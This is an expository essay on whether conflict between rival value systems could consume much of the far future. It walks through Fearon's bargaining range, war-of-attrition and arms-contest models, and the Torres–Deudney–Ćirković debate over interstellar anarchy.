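# War between rival value systems in the long-run future

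## What a conflict between value systems is, and why war is a puzzle

A value system is a set of aims by which an agent or group judges how to use resources. People have value systems, and so do states, churches and political movements to the extent that their members act on shared aims. A machine that pursues goals would also have one, and a civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy might too. When the holders of two value systems want to use the same land, energy or matter differently, they have something to fight over. The long-run future, meaning the next thousands to billions of years and any settlement of space in that time, offers a great deal of all three. Violence over these resources might be brief, or it might last so long and spread so far that fighting becomes a large part of what the future contains.

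In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes a hypothetical future controlled by two ideologies. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to cut that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats have to go. The two camps could agree on every fact about how many animals live in a forest and how much pain they feel, and still want opposite things for the forest. Tomasik distinguishes facts, which are the same for everyone, from values, which are drives that differ from one organism to the next. Evidence can in principle bring beliefs about facts together, but a disagreement over values may persist even as both sides learn more.

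### From disagreement to violence

A disagreement about values does little harm by itself. The ecologists and the welfarists could live in the same town for centuries and do no more than argue. They compete peacefully when they pursue the same scarce thing, such as votes, converts or unclaimed territory, while leaving each other's people and property alone. This can still be wasteful. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a race to colonise the universe in which nobody has to attack anybody, but each party uses up resources to get ahead even though all of them would prefer to go slower.

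Arming is spending on the means to attack or resist attack, and it is costly whether or not war follows. The political scientist James Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, states can use weapons to deter attack or take territory, but also to gain leverage in other disputes, so they have reason to buy them even in peacetime. Arming to deter a rival also reduces what a state gains from peace, so the state has less to lose by going to war.

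Violence is the use of force to destroy, seize or disable what the other side has, and war is sustained violence between organised sides. The question of how long conflict would last is treated here as a question about war. The other categories still matter to the answer, because two sides that arm indefinitely without fighting could waste nearly as much as two that fight.

### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that it is not obvious why rivals would go to war, even when their values are opposed and no one can restrain them. Wars destroy lives and resources, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever outcome a war produces, both would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting. The puzzle is what prevents them from agreeing on it in advance.

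Some familiar explanations of war don't explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. One is that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Even if so, a deal could have given each side its expected gain and spared both the losses of fighting. Another is that no higher authority exists to forbid war. That explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would do so when a less destructive option is available. By Fearon's argument, then, the lack of any government across interstellar distances would not be enough by itself to produce endless war in the far future.

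In Tomasik's story, the two camps race to control the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, and the winner imposes its values everywhere. Each camp rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning. The race therefore has an expected value, or average payoff weighted by probability, of 50 for each camp.

Fearon treats war as a lottery of this kind with an entry fee. Let the whole prize be worth 1. A peaceful deal gives side A a share x and side B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both expressed as shares of the prize. Then:

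- War is worth p − a to A, so A prefers any deal in which x is greater than p − a.
- War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any deal in which 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b.

Every share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

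Suppose that A is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.6, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a fifth of the prize by fighting, so a = b = 0.2. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will accept any share above 0.2, which leaves up to 0.8 for A. Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore leaves both better off than war. If they split the prize in line with their chances of winning, 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, each gets 0.2 more than it would expect from war. Both sides would expect war to leave them better off than getting nothing, but worse off than this split.

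Changes in strength shift the range but don't eliminate it. At p = 0.7, it runs from 0.5 to 0.9. Changes in the cost of war make the range wider or narrower. The size of the prize also matters, because a and b measure the cost of war relative to what the sides could win. If the prize were a thousand times larger and the war cost the same in absolute terms, the range in the original example would shrink to between 0.5998 and 0.6002. The sides would save as much as before by settling, but a tiny error about who is stronger could now prevent them from finding a deal. This is a concern for a contest over galaxies, unless the cost of fighting grows with the stakes, as it may well do.

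The argument shows that good deals exist but does not determine which one the sides will choose. Tomasik reads Fearon as saying that they should settle at roughly the odds of victory. That split is natural and always lies inside the range, but the model does not require it. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep almost 0.8 of the prize, while if B makes the offer, A gets just over 0.4. The sides still have to bargain over the two fifths in between, and that bargaining can go wrong.

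*Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), describes one of their models, in which each side can try to stake an irrevocable claim to more than it now holds, for instance by sending troops into disputed land. An attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one side succeeds, the other gives way. If both succeed, neither can back down and they fight. When both sides try, this happens with probability q², or one time in four when q is a half. If attempts take few enough resources, the only equilibrium is for both sides to try. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In this one, both sides would prefer to change their choices together. In a variant of the model, making war more destructive also makes it more likely, because a side that fears war more gives up more to avoid it, so the other side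 gains more by staking a claim.

Still, real rivals do reach deals. Baliga and Sjöström mention Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

### What the result takes for granted

The bargaining range exists under assumptions that Fearon thought mild for states. Some of them are less mild for value systems in general.

The prize has to be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate for an indivisible prize with payments or concessions elsewhere. Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature, and Powell (2006) argued that the apparent cases are really ones in which the sides cannot credibly commit to keeping an agreement.

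The argument that war is a puzzle assumes that neither side is risk-seeking. A side that is neutral or averse to risk likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and could think of few such leaders, with Hitler as a possible example. But a value system can favor such gambles without anyone being reckless. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, a guaranteed half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, while a coin toss for all of it is worth half as much.

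If both sides in the worked example are such agents, and costs are now counted as shares of the value of total victory, A needs a share whose square exceeds 0.4, or about 0.63 of the prize. B needs one whose square exceeds 0.2, or about 0.45. Together they need 1.08 of the prize, so no division satisfies both. Both would still do better to draw lots at the same odds as the war and avoid its cost, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but that is a guess about which minds will exist. The case for peaceful division depends partly on this guess, because two such agents may have no division that both prefer to war.

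The sides also need to agree on how strong each of them is. Fearon has two parties bargain over $100 with a war that costs each of them $20. If both feel certain to win, each holds out for $80 and no split satisfies both. In the example above, no deal is acceptable to both sides once B puts its own chance of victory above 0.8 while A still puts its own at 0.6. Fearon points out that there can be only one true probability, so rational rivals should realise that an acceptable deal exists even when their estimates differ, though finding it is difficult.

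Deals must also hold. A share that B can take back next year is worth less to A than the secure share used in the comparison with war.

Fearon concluded that rational states go to war for essentially two reasons. The first is private information, where one side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to lie about them. The second is commitment problems, where a deal fails because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it.

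A further condition is that fighting must be something each side would rather avoid, which is easy to miss because it is nearly always true of states. Carlsmith describes agents with "locust-like" value systems, who aim only to grow and consume as fast as possible and who like building weapons. Someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants happiness both have reason not to burn the resources they are competing for. The locusts want to burn those resources, so they gain nothing from coordinating. It is unclear whether anything like them will ever exist, and Carlsmith offers them as an illustration rather than a forecast.

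Finally, the model has two unified actors who fight one decisive war, after which the game ends. But a value system may have millions of holders who never meet, and some of them may profit from a war while others bear the losses. The assumption of a single decisive war matters more here, because it leaves out how long wars last. Fearon's question applies throughout a war, since two sides in its thousandth year could still avoid another year of losses by settling. A long war therefore needs either a lasting obstacle to agreement or a series of new ones.

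### How much of the future a war could take up

"Much of the future" can mean a large share of its time, of its resources, or of the minds that ever live in it, and these shares can differ greatly. Tomasik gives rough figures for the scale: the Milky Way is 100,000 light-years across and has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, while the Virgo Supercluster, which contains it, is 110 million light-years across and has about 200 trillion. He supposes for the sake of argument that a trillion years remain before cosmic expansion pulls the parts of the supercluster out of each other's reach.

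A war that lasted that whole trillion years but stayed inside the Milky Way would involve at most 0.2 per cent of the supercluster's stars. If a war instead involved every star in the supercluster but lasted 110 million years, just long enough for one signal to cross it, it would take up about 0.01 per cent of the time. Many short wars could also add up to a long total time at war. Tomasik expects that minds in galaxies out of contact with one another may develop different values over billions of years, so even if the signatories of an early peace kept it, their descendants could still fight one another.

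Counting the minds affected can again change how large a war seems. Machines without any experiences could fight over uninhabited stars and use up a great deal of matter while hurting no one, whereas a brief war in a crowded region might affect a large share of everyone who will ever live. The number of minds is the better measure for someone who cares mainly about suffering. Someone who cares about what else the matter and energy could have built needs to know the share of resources used, including what the sides use for arms between wars.

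There are roughly three views on whether war could take up much of the future. Some think conflict could persist, because rivals who cannot trust each other's promises, or who cannot bear what the other would do with even a modest share, may never reach a lasting peace. Others expect rivals to compromise by agreeing on a division or joint plan instead of fighting for total control, because this usually offers each side more than fighting does. Still others think the fighting would end even without a compromise, because the distances are too great, because holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing one (which makes space "defence-dominant"), or because one side wins early and permanently. Carlsmith reports that people tell him all the time that they are confident space warfare is defence-dominant, and he is surprised that they can be so sure.

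## How a war of attrition consumes the prize

In Fearon's model of war as a lottery, each side pays a fixed cost that it knows beforehand. In most real wars, the cost depends on how long the two sides keep fighting, which each side partly controls. A war of attrition is a contest in which each side pays a cost for as long as it holds out, and the side that holds out longest takes the prize. The model comes from biology, where Maynard Smith (1974) developed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* for animals that compete by displaying at each other without fighting. Economists later applied it to firms in overcrowded industries and to political lobbying, as Levin (2004) notes in *Wars of Attrition*.

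Dissipation is the share of a prize's value that the contestants spend fighting over it. In the simplest version of the model, dissipation is complete, meaning the two sides together spend, on average, exactly what the prize is worth.

### The symmetric model

Suppose the prize is worth V to each side, and each side loses resources worth c per unit of time while they fight. Neither side can win by force, but either can quit at any moment, which ends the fighting and gives the other side the prize. Both sides know V and c.

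Suppose that the prize is worth V = 100, that each side loses c = 1 per unit of time, and that both plan to quit after 40 units, with a coin toss to break the tie. Each expects to gain 10, which is an even chance at the prize, worth 50, minus the 40 lost in fighting. But a side that planned to stay for 41 units would always win and gain 60, so each has reason to plan to stay slightly longer than the other. If both plan to stay for more than 50 units, each expects a net loss and would do better to leave at the start. Therefore, no fixed stopping time is stable if both sides use it.

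A random stopping time can be stable. The rate at which each side must quit follows in four steps:

1. If side A stays for another short moment dt, it pays c × dt.
2. If side B quits at rate h, there is a chance h × dt that B quits in that moment and A wins V. Staying therefore brings A an expected h × V × dt.
3. If hV is greater than c, A should stay. If hV is less than c, A should leave. A is willing to leave the timing to chance only if hV = c, so B must quit at rate c/V.
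4. The same reasoning applies to B, so A must also quit at rate c/V.

In the third step, the cost of staying equals the prize times the rival's quitting rate. *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* derives the same condition for costs that change over time.

If each side quits at the constant rate c/V, the chance that a given side is still willing to fight at time t is e^(−ct/V). Maynard Smith uses the total x that a side is prepared to spend, which has probability density (1/V)e^(−x/V) and mean V. The war ends when either side quits, so it ends at rate 2c/V and has an expected length of V/(2c). Both sides spend at rate c until then, so their expected combined spending is 2c × V/(2c) = V. Each side has an even chance of winning V and expects to spend V/2, so its expected gain is zero.

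With V = 100 and c = 1, each side has about a 1 per cent chance of quitting in any unit of time. The expected length is 50 units and the expected joint cost is 100. Half of such wars end within about 35 units, but about 37 per cent last longer than 50, so their joint cost exceeds the prize. About 13.5 per cent (e^(−2)) last longer than 100 units, and in these each side, including the winner, spends more than the whole prize.

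Maynard Smith found some support for this pattern in Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. The contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end. This is only weak evidence about wars, because armies, unlike displaying fish, can destroy each other.

The rate at which each side uses up resources affects how long the war lasts but not how much it wastes. If both sides used them up ten times as fast, the average war would be a tenth as long and would still consume V in total. For the expected length to reach a billion years, each side would have to use up only one two-billionth of the prize per year. A war of attrition could therefore take up much of the future's time only if each side gave up very little per year. An intense war could waste just as much of the prize within decades.

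### When losing means living under the other side's values

Maynard Smith explains that V measures how much better it is to win than to lose. An animal that loses a contest over food can look elsewhere, so V is only the effort of finding another meal. The expected gain from such contests can therefore be zero without the population starving.

The same correction matters for value systems. Suppose winning is worth W to each side and losing is worth L. A side that quits gets L, so it is fighting for a prize of V = W − L. Its expected gain over quitting at once is zero, so it expects only L from the war.

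Tomasik gives each of his two camps an expected value of 50, which leaves out whatever they spend on the race. If they fought a war of attrition, that spending would on average cancel the whole 50. The table shows how the result changes as losing gets worse, with W = 100 and c = 1 held fixed.

| Value of losing (L) | Prize (V = W − L) | Expected length | Expected joint cost | Each side expects from war | Each side expects from a coin toss |
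|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| −100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 0 |

In the first row, each side thinks the other's rule would be nearly as good as its own, and the war is short and consumes little. In the last row, each side thinks the other's rule would be as bad as its own would be good, and the war lasts ten times as long and consumes ten times as much. These rivals would also gain the most by tossing a coin instead of fighting. The figures include the suffering of third parties only if one of the sides cares about it.

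The table assumes that both sides feel equally strongly. When they don't, the model implies, strangely, that the side that cares more is more likely to lose. Suppose that V is 200 for A and 100 for B. B has to quit at a rate of 1 in 200 to keep A indifferent, and A has to quit at a rate of 1 in 100 to keep B indifferent. The war lasts about 67 units, compared with 50 when the prize was worth 100 to both sides. Because A quits at twice B's rate, it wins only a third of the time.

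Similarly, the side with lower fighting costs is more likely to give up. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee 2006) calls this a defect of the theory and traces it to the assumption that a side can only stay or leave, when in reality a side with cheap resources could bring in enough of them to force its rival to withdraw. This makes the model a poor guide to which of two unequal value systems would win, but the claim that mutual abhorrence lengthens wars is fairly intuitive and doesn't depend on this defect.

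### When one side gives way

The two sides need not behave alike. Suppose that A will never quit and that B knows this. B does best to leave at once, so A never has to fight a long war. This too is an equilibrium, and neither side wastes any resources.

Maynard Smith showed that any difference visible to both sides can settle which one gives way, even if it doesn't affect who would last longer in a fight. Suppose the first to arrive is prepared to spend more than the prize's value, V, and the second always leaves. The second could win only by spending more than the prize is worth, so it has no reason to stay. If each contestant arrives first half the time, its average gain is V/2, the same as if a coin toss decided who got the prize.

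Maynard Smith's main example is an experiment on hamadryas baboons that Kummer reported in 1971. Kummer put a male and a female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched from outside the enclosure. When the second male was let in, he avoided a conflict and left the female to the first. Kummer later repeated the experiment with a different female and the two males' roles swapped. The first arrival again kept the female, although the order of arrival had nothing to do with which male was stronger.

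The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) prove that random quitting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the symmetric game, meaning the only one that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it. This is compatible with the baboons' behavior, because contestants in the symmetric game have no roles they could use to decide who should leave.

Rival value systems could use similar conventions, such as letting whoever reaches a star first keep it. But such a convention works only if both sides agree on which of them is the owner. If two creeds claim to be the original owners of the same land, and each is ready to spend 120 on a prize worth 100, the convention leads them to spend 240 between them.

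A war of attrition can occur even when both sides know which of them would gain more by quitting. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) considers two firms in a market whose prospects rise and fall unpredictably, where each would earn more if the other left. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon had concluded earlier that year that if the firms would get different amounts from selling their assets, one of them leaves without any attrition. Décamps and colleagues found that this conclusion depended on considering too few strategies. In the equilibrium they added, the firms can still wear each other down, because the one with less to gain from selling may or may not leave each time the market falls to a certain level, while the other stays unless the market falls further.

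### Rivals who do not know how much the other cares

So far, we have assumed that each side knows how much the other values winning. Bishop and Cannings studied the case in which each side knows only its own valuation. According to *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985), Bishop and Cannings found an equilibrium in which the contestants do gain on average. In this equilibrium, a side that values the prize more plans to hold out longer, and neither side needs to choose its stopping time at random.

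Suppose each side's valuation of the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and fighting costs each side 1 per unit of time. A side with valuation v fights until this cost equals v times the rate at which its rival is likely to quit. By then, any rival with a lower valuation would already have quit. In the symmetric equilibrium, the side therefore quits at time T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v). A side with a valuation of 0.5 holds out for up to about 0.19 units of time. A side with a valuation of 0.9 holds out for up to about 1.4 units, which would cost it more than the prize is worth to it.

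The war ends when the less eager side quits. Averaged over all pairs of valuations, each side has spent a sixth of a unit by then, or a third between them. The more eager side wins, and its valuation averages two thirds, so the fighting uses up half of the expected value and leaves each side an expected gain of one sixth. A coin toss would give each side an expected gain of one quarter. The war gives the prize to the side that wants it more, but in this case the fighting uses up more value than that adds.

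This game has many other equilibria. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that there is generally a continuum of them when both sides have private information. In some cases, the equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other. Nalebuff and Riley point out that very lopsided equilibria can consume few resources, since one side nearly always gives way early.

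The lopsided equilibria can disappear if there is some chance that a contestant will never give in. Nalebuff and Riley find that only one equilibrium then remains, and that it is symmetric if the two sides draw their valuations from the same distribution. In a war between value systems, it would be hard for either side to be sure that its rival is not fanatical. Even a slight suspicion on both sides could rule out the outcome in which one of them reliably backs down and little is wasted.

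The same change also limits how long the other contestants fight. If the chance of meeting a fanatic is 1 per cent and valuations again run from 0 to 1, even the ordinary contestant who values the prize most quits within 4.6 units of time. Two fanatics would meet in only one of every 10,000 contests, but neither would quit, so their war would last until something else ended it.

### Contests that arms or budgets decide

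Many conflicts are decided by force rather than by one side choosing to leave. Each side builds up its forces, and the more it spends relative to its rival, the better its chance of winning. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) uses the common assumption that if A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability x/(x + y).

A's expected gain is then Vx/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so A keeps spending until Vy/(x + y)² = 1. When the two sides are alike, x = y, and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each side spends V/4, and together they spend half the prize. With V = 100, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

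The answer is also half in the example with private valuations, but this is a coincidence. Here the share spent depends on how much a small lead in arms matters. If A's chance of winning is x^m/(x^m + y^m), the same calculation gives spending of mV/4 per side, as long as m is no greater than 2. The rivals together spend a quarter of the prize when m = 0.5, where a lead in arms helps less, and all of it when m = 2. A race for unsettled galaxies could use up much of their value in a similar way.

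Skaperdas also shows that rivals who settle may still spend heavily on arms. If they expect to divide the prize according to their chances of winning, each still spends V/4 on arms to improve its share, which uses up half the prize even though they never fight. If they would split the prize equally regardless of arms, neither has a reason to arm. Rivals who know that a war would destroy part of the prize, and who split the savings from avoiding it, fall between these cases. If the war would destroy 40 per cent of the prize, they together spend 30 per cent of it on arms. They arm less when war would be more destructive, because military strength then counts for less in the bargain.

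Budgets limit waste more directly. Suppose that in the original war of attrition, with V = 100 and c = 1, A can afford to fight for 40 units of time and B for only 30, and both know this. A can guarantee a win by spending at most 30, so A won't quit, and B therefore leaves at once. Budgets of 400 and 300 give the same result. Once the war has passed 200 units, A would need to spend less than 100 more to outlast B, so B would leave at that point. Both can foresee this, so B would leave by 100 and, by the same reasoning, at the start. If both sides have exactly 30 to spend and a coin toss decides the winner when they run out, they may both fight to the end, but they can't waste more than 60 between them.

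Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, describe a similar result for the dollar auction, in which two people take turns bidding for a dollar and both must pay their bids. O'Neill showed in 1986 that if the bidders have limited budgets and reason perfectly, the first bid drives the other player out. But in experiments, people often keep bidding past a dollar. O'Neill concluded that this was irrational, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that fully rational rivals can do much the same thing in war.

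### Fighting on after losses exceed the stakes

Part of the explanation is in Maynard Smith's model. After 100 units of time, each side has spent as much as the whole prize is worth and cannot recover any of it by quitting. Fighting for another unit of time still uses up resources worth 1 and offers a 1 per cent chance of winning 100, as it did at the start, and the expected time remaining is still 50 units. If a side was right to fight at the start, it has just as much reason to fight now, though at every moment it would do equally well by quitting.

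Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe a war that rational rivals strictly prefer to continue. In their main example, two sides dispute a prize worth 12, and each starts with resources of 30. They can negotiate in every period, and if negotiation fails they fight a battle. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and has an 18 per cent chance of making one of them collapse. The survivor takes the prize and everything the loser has left. If only one side attacks, it runs no risk of collapse, and the other side bears the full 18 per cent risk. Neither side has any private information.

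The two sides fight 12 battles and make peace in the 13th period, if neither has collapsed by then. Each has spent 12 units, and the 48 that remain, including the prize, give them 24 apiece if they share equally. Either side would have had 30 if it had handed over the prize at the start and been left in peace.

The two sides don't settle earlier because neither could trust the other to keep the peace. An equal division in the first period would give each side 36 units. A surprise attack would give a side an 18 per cent chance of taking the 70 units left after the battle, which is worth 12.6 on average. There is an 82 per cent chance that the attack would fail and the war would go on, with an expected value of about 30.1 to each side, which adds 24.7. The attack is therefore worth 37.3, more than the 36 from keeping the peace, so the peace would collapse.

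By the 13th period there is less left to seize. Half of what remains is worth 24, slightly more than the 23.97 an attack is worth. A broken truce would also be damaging at this point, because the next chance of a stable peace doesn't come until the 20th period. Both sides would have liked to protect an earlier peace by threatening a long war, but neither threat was credible, because each knew the other would settle as soon as it could.

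A settlement after 12 battles is unusual even in this example, because the chance that neither side collapses by then is 0.82^12, or about 9 per cent. The average war has about five battles and a joint cost of about 10, which is less than the prize's value. At the start, each side expects to end up with about 31, slightly more than the 30 it would keep by conceding. Still, the joint cost exceeds the prize's value in about three wars out of ten.

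The length of the war also depends on how rich the sides are. With starting resources of 35 instead of 30, they fight 17 battles before the first possible settlement. Larger budgets give each side more to lose in a long war, but also more to capture. If this carries over to wars between civilisations, great wealth would be a reason to expect longer wars.

Agastya and McAfee find another reason to keep fighting in a model that resembles a tug of war. The front moves along a series of positions between the two sides' home bases. In each period, both sides choose how much effort to make, and the front moves one step towards the side that made less. The war ends when the front reaches either base. Winning has a positive value, losing has a negative one, and an endless stalemate is worth zero.

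When the front is near the middle, both sides may expect a negative result from the rest of the war and wish it had never begun. But a side that quits loses immediately, which is worse than what it expects from fighting on. A side close to defeat has a further reason to continue, because it prefers a distant loss to an immediate one.

This model also allows for a draw. When the front is within some part of the middle, both sides may think that no effort is worthwhile, so the front stays where it is and the waste stops. Agastya and McAfee find that draws are more likely when the sides care less about the distant future. By that reasoning, value systems that plan for billions of years would be less likely to settle into a draw.

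Agastya and McAfee apply the model to colonial wars, where the defenders may cease to exist if they lose but the colonial power survives either way. As defeat becomes worse for the defenders, the colonial power can win from a narrower range of positions. In the limit, it loses unless it wins at once. But cheaper troops and supplies help the colonial power because, unlike in Maynard Smith's model, a side with lower costs is more likely to win.

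### When the waste is full, partial or nil

Full dissipation requires that both sides know they have the same stakes and costs, can fight for as long as they like, and have no way of deciding who should give way. Few rivals are that evenly matched. The sides waste nothing if they both recognise the same grounds for one of them to yield, or if they know that one has the larger budget and they reason as carefully as O'Neill's bidders. Even then, they avoid waste only if they have not already spent much on arms.

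Most conflicts between value systems would probably fall in between. Uncertainty about the other side's stakes reduces dissipation to about half in the example with private valuations. Dissipation is also about half in a contest where a lead in arms improves a side's odds without guaranteeing victory. Neither figure holds in general. The risk of surprise attack can keep sides fighting until their losses exceed the stakes, although in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example this happens in a minority of wars.

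Wasting only part of the prize could still be disastrous for rivals who abhor each other. If victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth −100, the prize is the difference, 200. If the war wastes half of it, the two sides lose 100, as much as either could have gained from ruling everything.

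## The view that conflict could take up much of the future

A single war of attrition ends when one side quits or collapses, so even a ruinous one might occupy only a small part of history. People who expect conflict to take up much of the future think new wars would keep starting, or rivals would prepare for them indefinitely. They argue that nobody could police a colonized universe and that competition would favor value systems whose followers expand and fight. Some add that a race for territory could use up much of what the rivals want, even if nobody attacked.

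### No authority could reach far enough

The philosopher Phil Torres made the case about policing in a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*, and summarised it in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) for the magazine *Nautilus*. Torres argued that settlers on different planets would evolve apart, and would redesign their own bodies and brains much faster than evolution could. They would also develop their own languages, religions and governments. Eventually, the inhabitants of one system might not understand what those of another wanted. They might even doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no obligation to spare them.

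Torres then applies the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. One side arms for defense, but its neighbor cannot be sure the weapons are only for defense, so the neighbor arms too. The first side takes this as a sign of hostility and arms further. This spiral can end in war even if everyone wants peace.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape such spirals by submitting to a "Leviathan", a government with a monopoly on force. Torres doubts that such a government could work in space, because its police would arrive too late. A call for help from the star Gliese 581 would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to get there. Gliese 581 is very close by cosmic standards; the Andromeda Galaxy, for example, is 2.5 million light-years away.

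Civilisations could also try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But Torres argues that in a galaxy with a vast number of species, the victim of an attack might not know who had launched it.

Torres's paper drew on the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* came out in 2020. Deudney expects that settling several planets would produce an anarchy "highly prone to total war". Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* explains that anarchy here means the lack of a higher authority that can reliably settle disputes. Settlers would also be free to do things that endanger everyone else. For example, Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI (*Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*). According to The Space Review, Deudney derives his forecast from 12 propositions about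 geopolitics and concludes that humanity should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries.

Deudney and Torres both fear extinction, but a war that killed everyone would be over quickly, so it would ruin the future without taking up much of it. Torres's paper also describes a lasting conflict in which civilisations live in "perpetual anxiety" whenever they are not fighting their neighbors. That would be closer to permanent arming than to permanent battle, though arming alone can waste a large share of rivals' resources.

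The philosopher John Danaher sets out Torres's argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). The argument is that peace in space requires some kind of Leviathan and no Leviathan is possible there, so settlers cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher points out that this conclusion is modest. It doesn't establish that such a war is likely, let alone that it would last billions of years.

The first premise is also doubtful. States on Earth have no common ruler, and most are at peace with most others. Political scientists have suggested that this is because democracies rarely fight each other and because trading partners lose too much by fighting. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democracies or trade with each other. That is true, but the lack of a ruler doesn't by itself solve Fearon's puzzle of why two sides would fight when both could do better by settling.

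Torres's argument is more convincing as a claim that distance and diversity could worsen Fearon's two causes of war, private information and commitment problems. Civilisations that barely understand each other would find it hard to judge each other's strength and resolve, and promises are easier to break when nobody nearby can enforce them.

But distance could make conflict less likely. Danaher notes that Hobbes's trap arises only when two sides want the same scarce resources and are close enough to fear each other. Isolated colonies that live off their own resources might meet neither condition, and Danaher sees little reason to care what neighbors 200 light-years away are doing. By this reasoning, staying on one crowded planet would be more dangerous than spreading out.

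This reply works well for colonies that care only about their own safety and comfort, but less well for those that care about what happens everywhere. Tomasik's animal welfarists would object to suffering in an ecosystem 200 light-years away even if its owners threatened no one. In a more extreme example from Torres's paper, a colony comes to believe that it should end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer.

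The astronomer Milan Ćirković published a longer reply in *Futures*, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that natural selection gave humans their aggression, territoriality and favoritism towards kin, and that minds that copy themselves and design their own successors need not keep these traits. He accepts that differing goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but thinks Torres has to show that they would be a major cause of war. Disputes between value systems are about differing goals, though, so removing inherited aggression might not help much.

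Ćirković's point about scale is stronger. Torres treats every kind of settlement as having the same problems, but communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System hardly matter. Ćirković suggests that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer. Delays reach thousands or millions of years only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. This is a good reason not to worry that a colony on Mars would lead to endless war, but it is less reassuring about the long-run future, since nearly all the stars anyone could settle are at those larger distances.

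He also doubts that anyone would cross interstellar space to steal. Even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, one to four billion would remain, by Tomasik's figures. Taking an unclaimed star would be much easier than conquering an inhabited system. A movement that wanted to spread its creed could broadcast it, which would take far fewer resources than sending a fleet. But if the movement wanted to stop what others were doing and they refused to listen, broadcasting wouldn't be enough.

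Finally, Ćirković argues that people will diversify on Earth as well, where their enemies are much closer. If diversity leads to war, staying on Earth would not prevent it, and the only remedy would be to suppress diversity everywhere. He thinks attempts to impose uniformity have caused more violence than diversity has.

Very little of this dispute rests on evidence, since there is no record of interstellar politics to check either side's forecasts against. Bayesian Investor's review *Dark Skies* (2023) praises much of Deudney's scholarship but says he offers little support for the prediction that his policies would turn out better than his opponents'.

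### Talks that take 110 million years

Tomasik illustrates how slow negotiation would be by imagining a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster. Each galaxy sends representatives, who travel as digital minds encoded in radio signals. Signals from the most distant galaxies take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions take as long to get back, so one round of talks takes 110 million years.

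The power needed for the signals isn't the main obstacle. Tomasik cites an estimate that a 22-terawatt transmission would be detectable from 720 light-years away, and notes that the range grows with the square root of the power. On that basis, a direct signal across 55 million light-years would need about 130 billion terawatts, or 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output. Relay stations could greatly reduce the power needed.

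Tomasik calculates that a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds, but adds that this ignores the expansion of space. Because the expansion is accelerating, standard cosmological figures imply that a signal sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. The same limit applies to the total distance covered by signals going back and forth, if we measure every trip by today's distances. Each round covers 110 million light-years, so about 150 rounds are possible.

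About half of these rounds would take place in the next 12 billion years. The rest would take longer and longer, and after roughly 100 billion years the outermost galaxies could no longer reach the centre. This estimate assumes that the whole supercluster expands with the universe, but gravity holds together its densest parts, which are groups of galaxies such as the Local Group, so expansion would not limit talks within them in this way. Tomasik also points out that galaxies could send new representatives before the old ones returned. That would allow more rounds, but each would bring less new information.

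A round within the Milky Way would take only about 100,000 years, and even a peace limited to the galaxy could cover an enormous number of minds.

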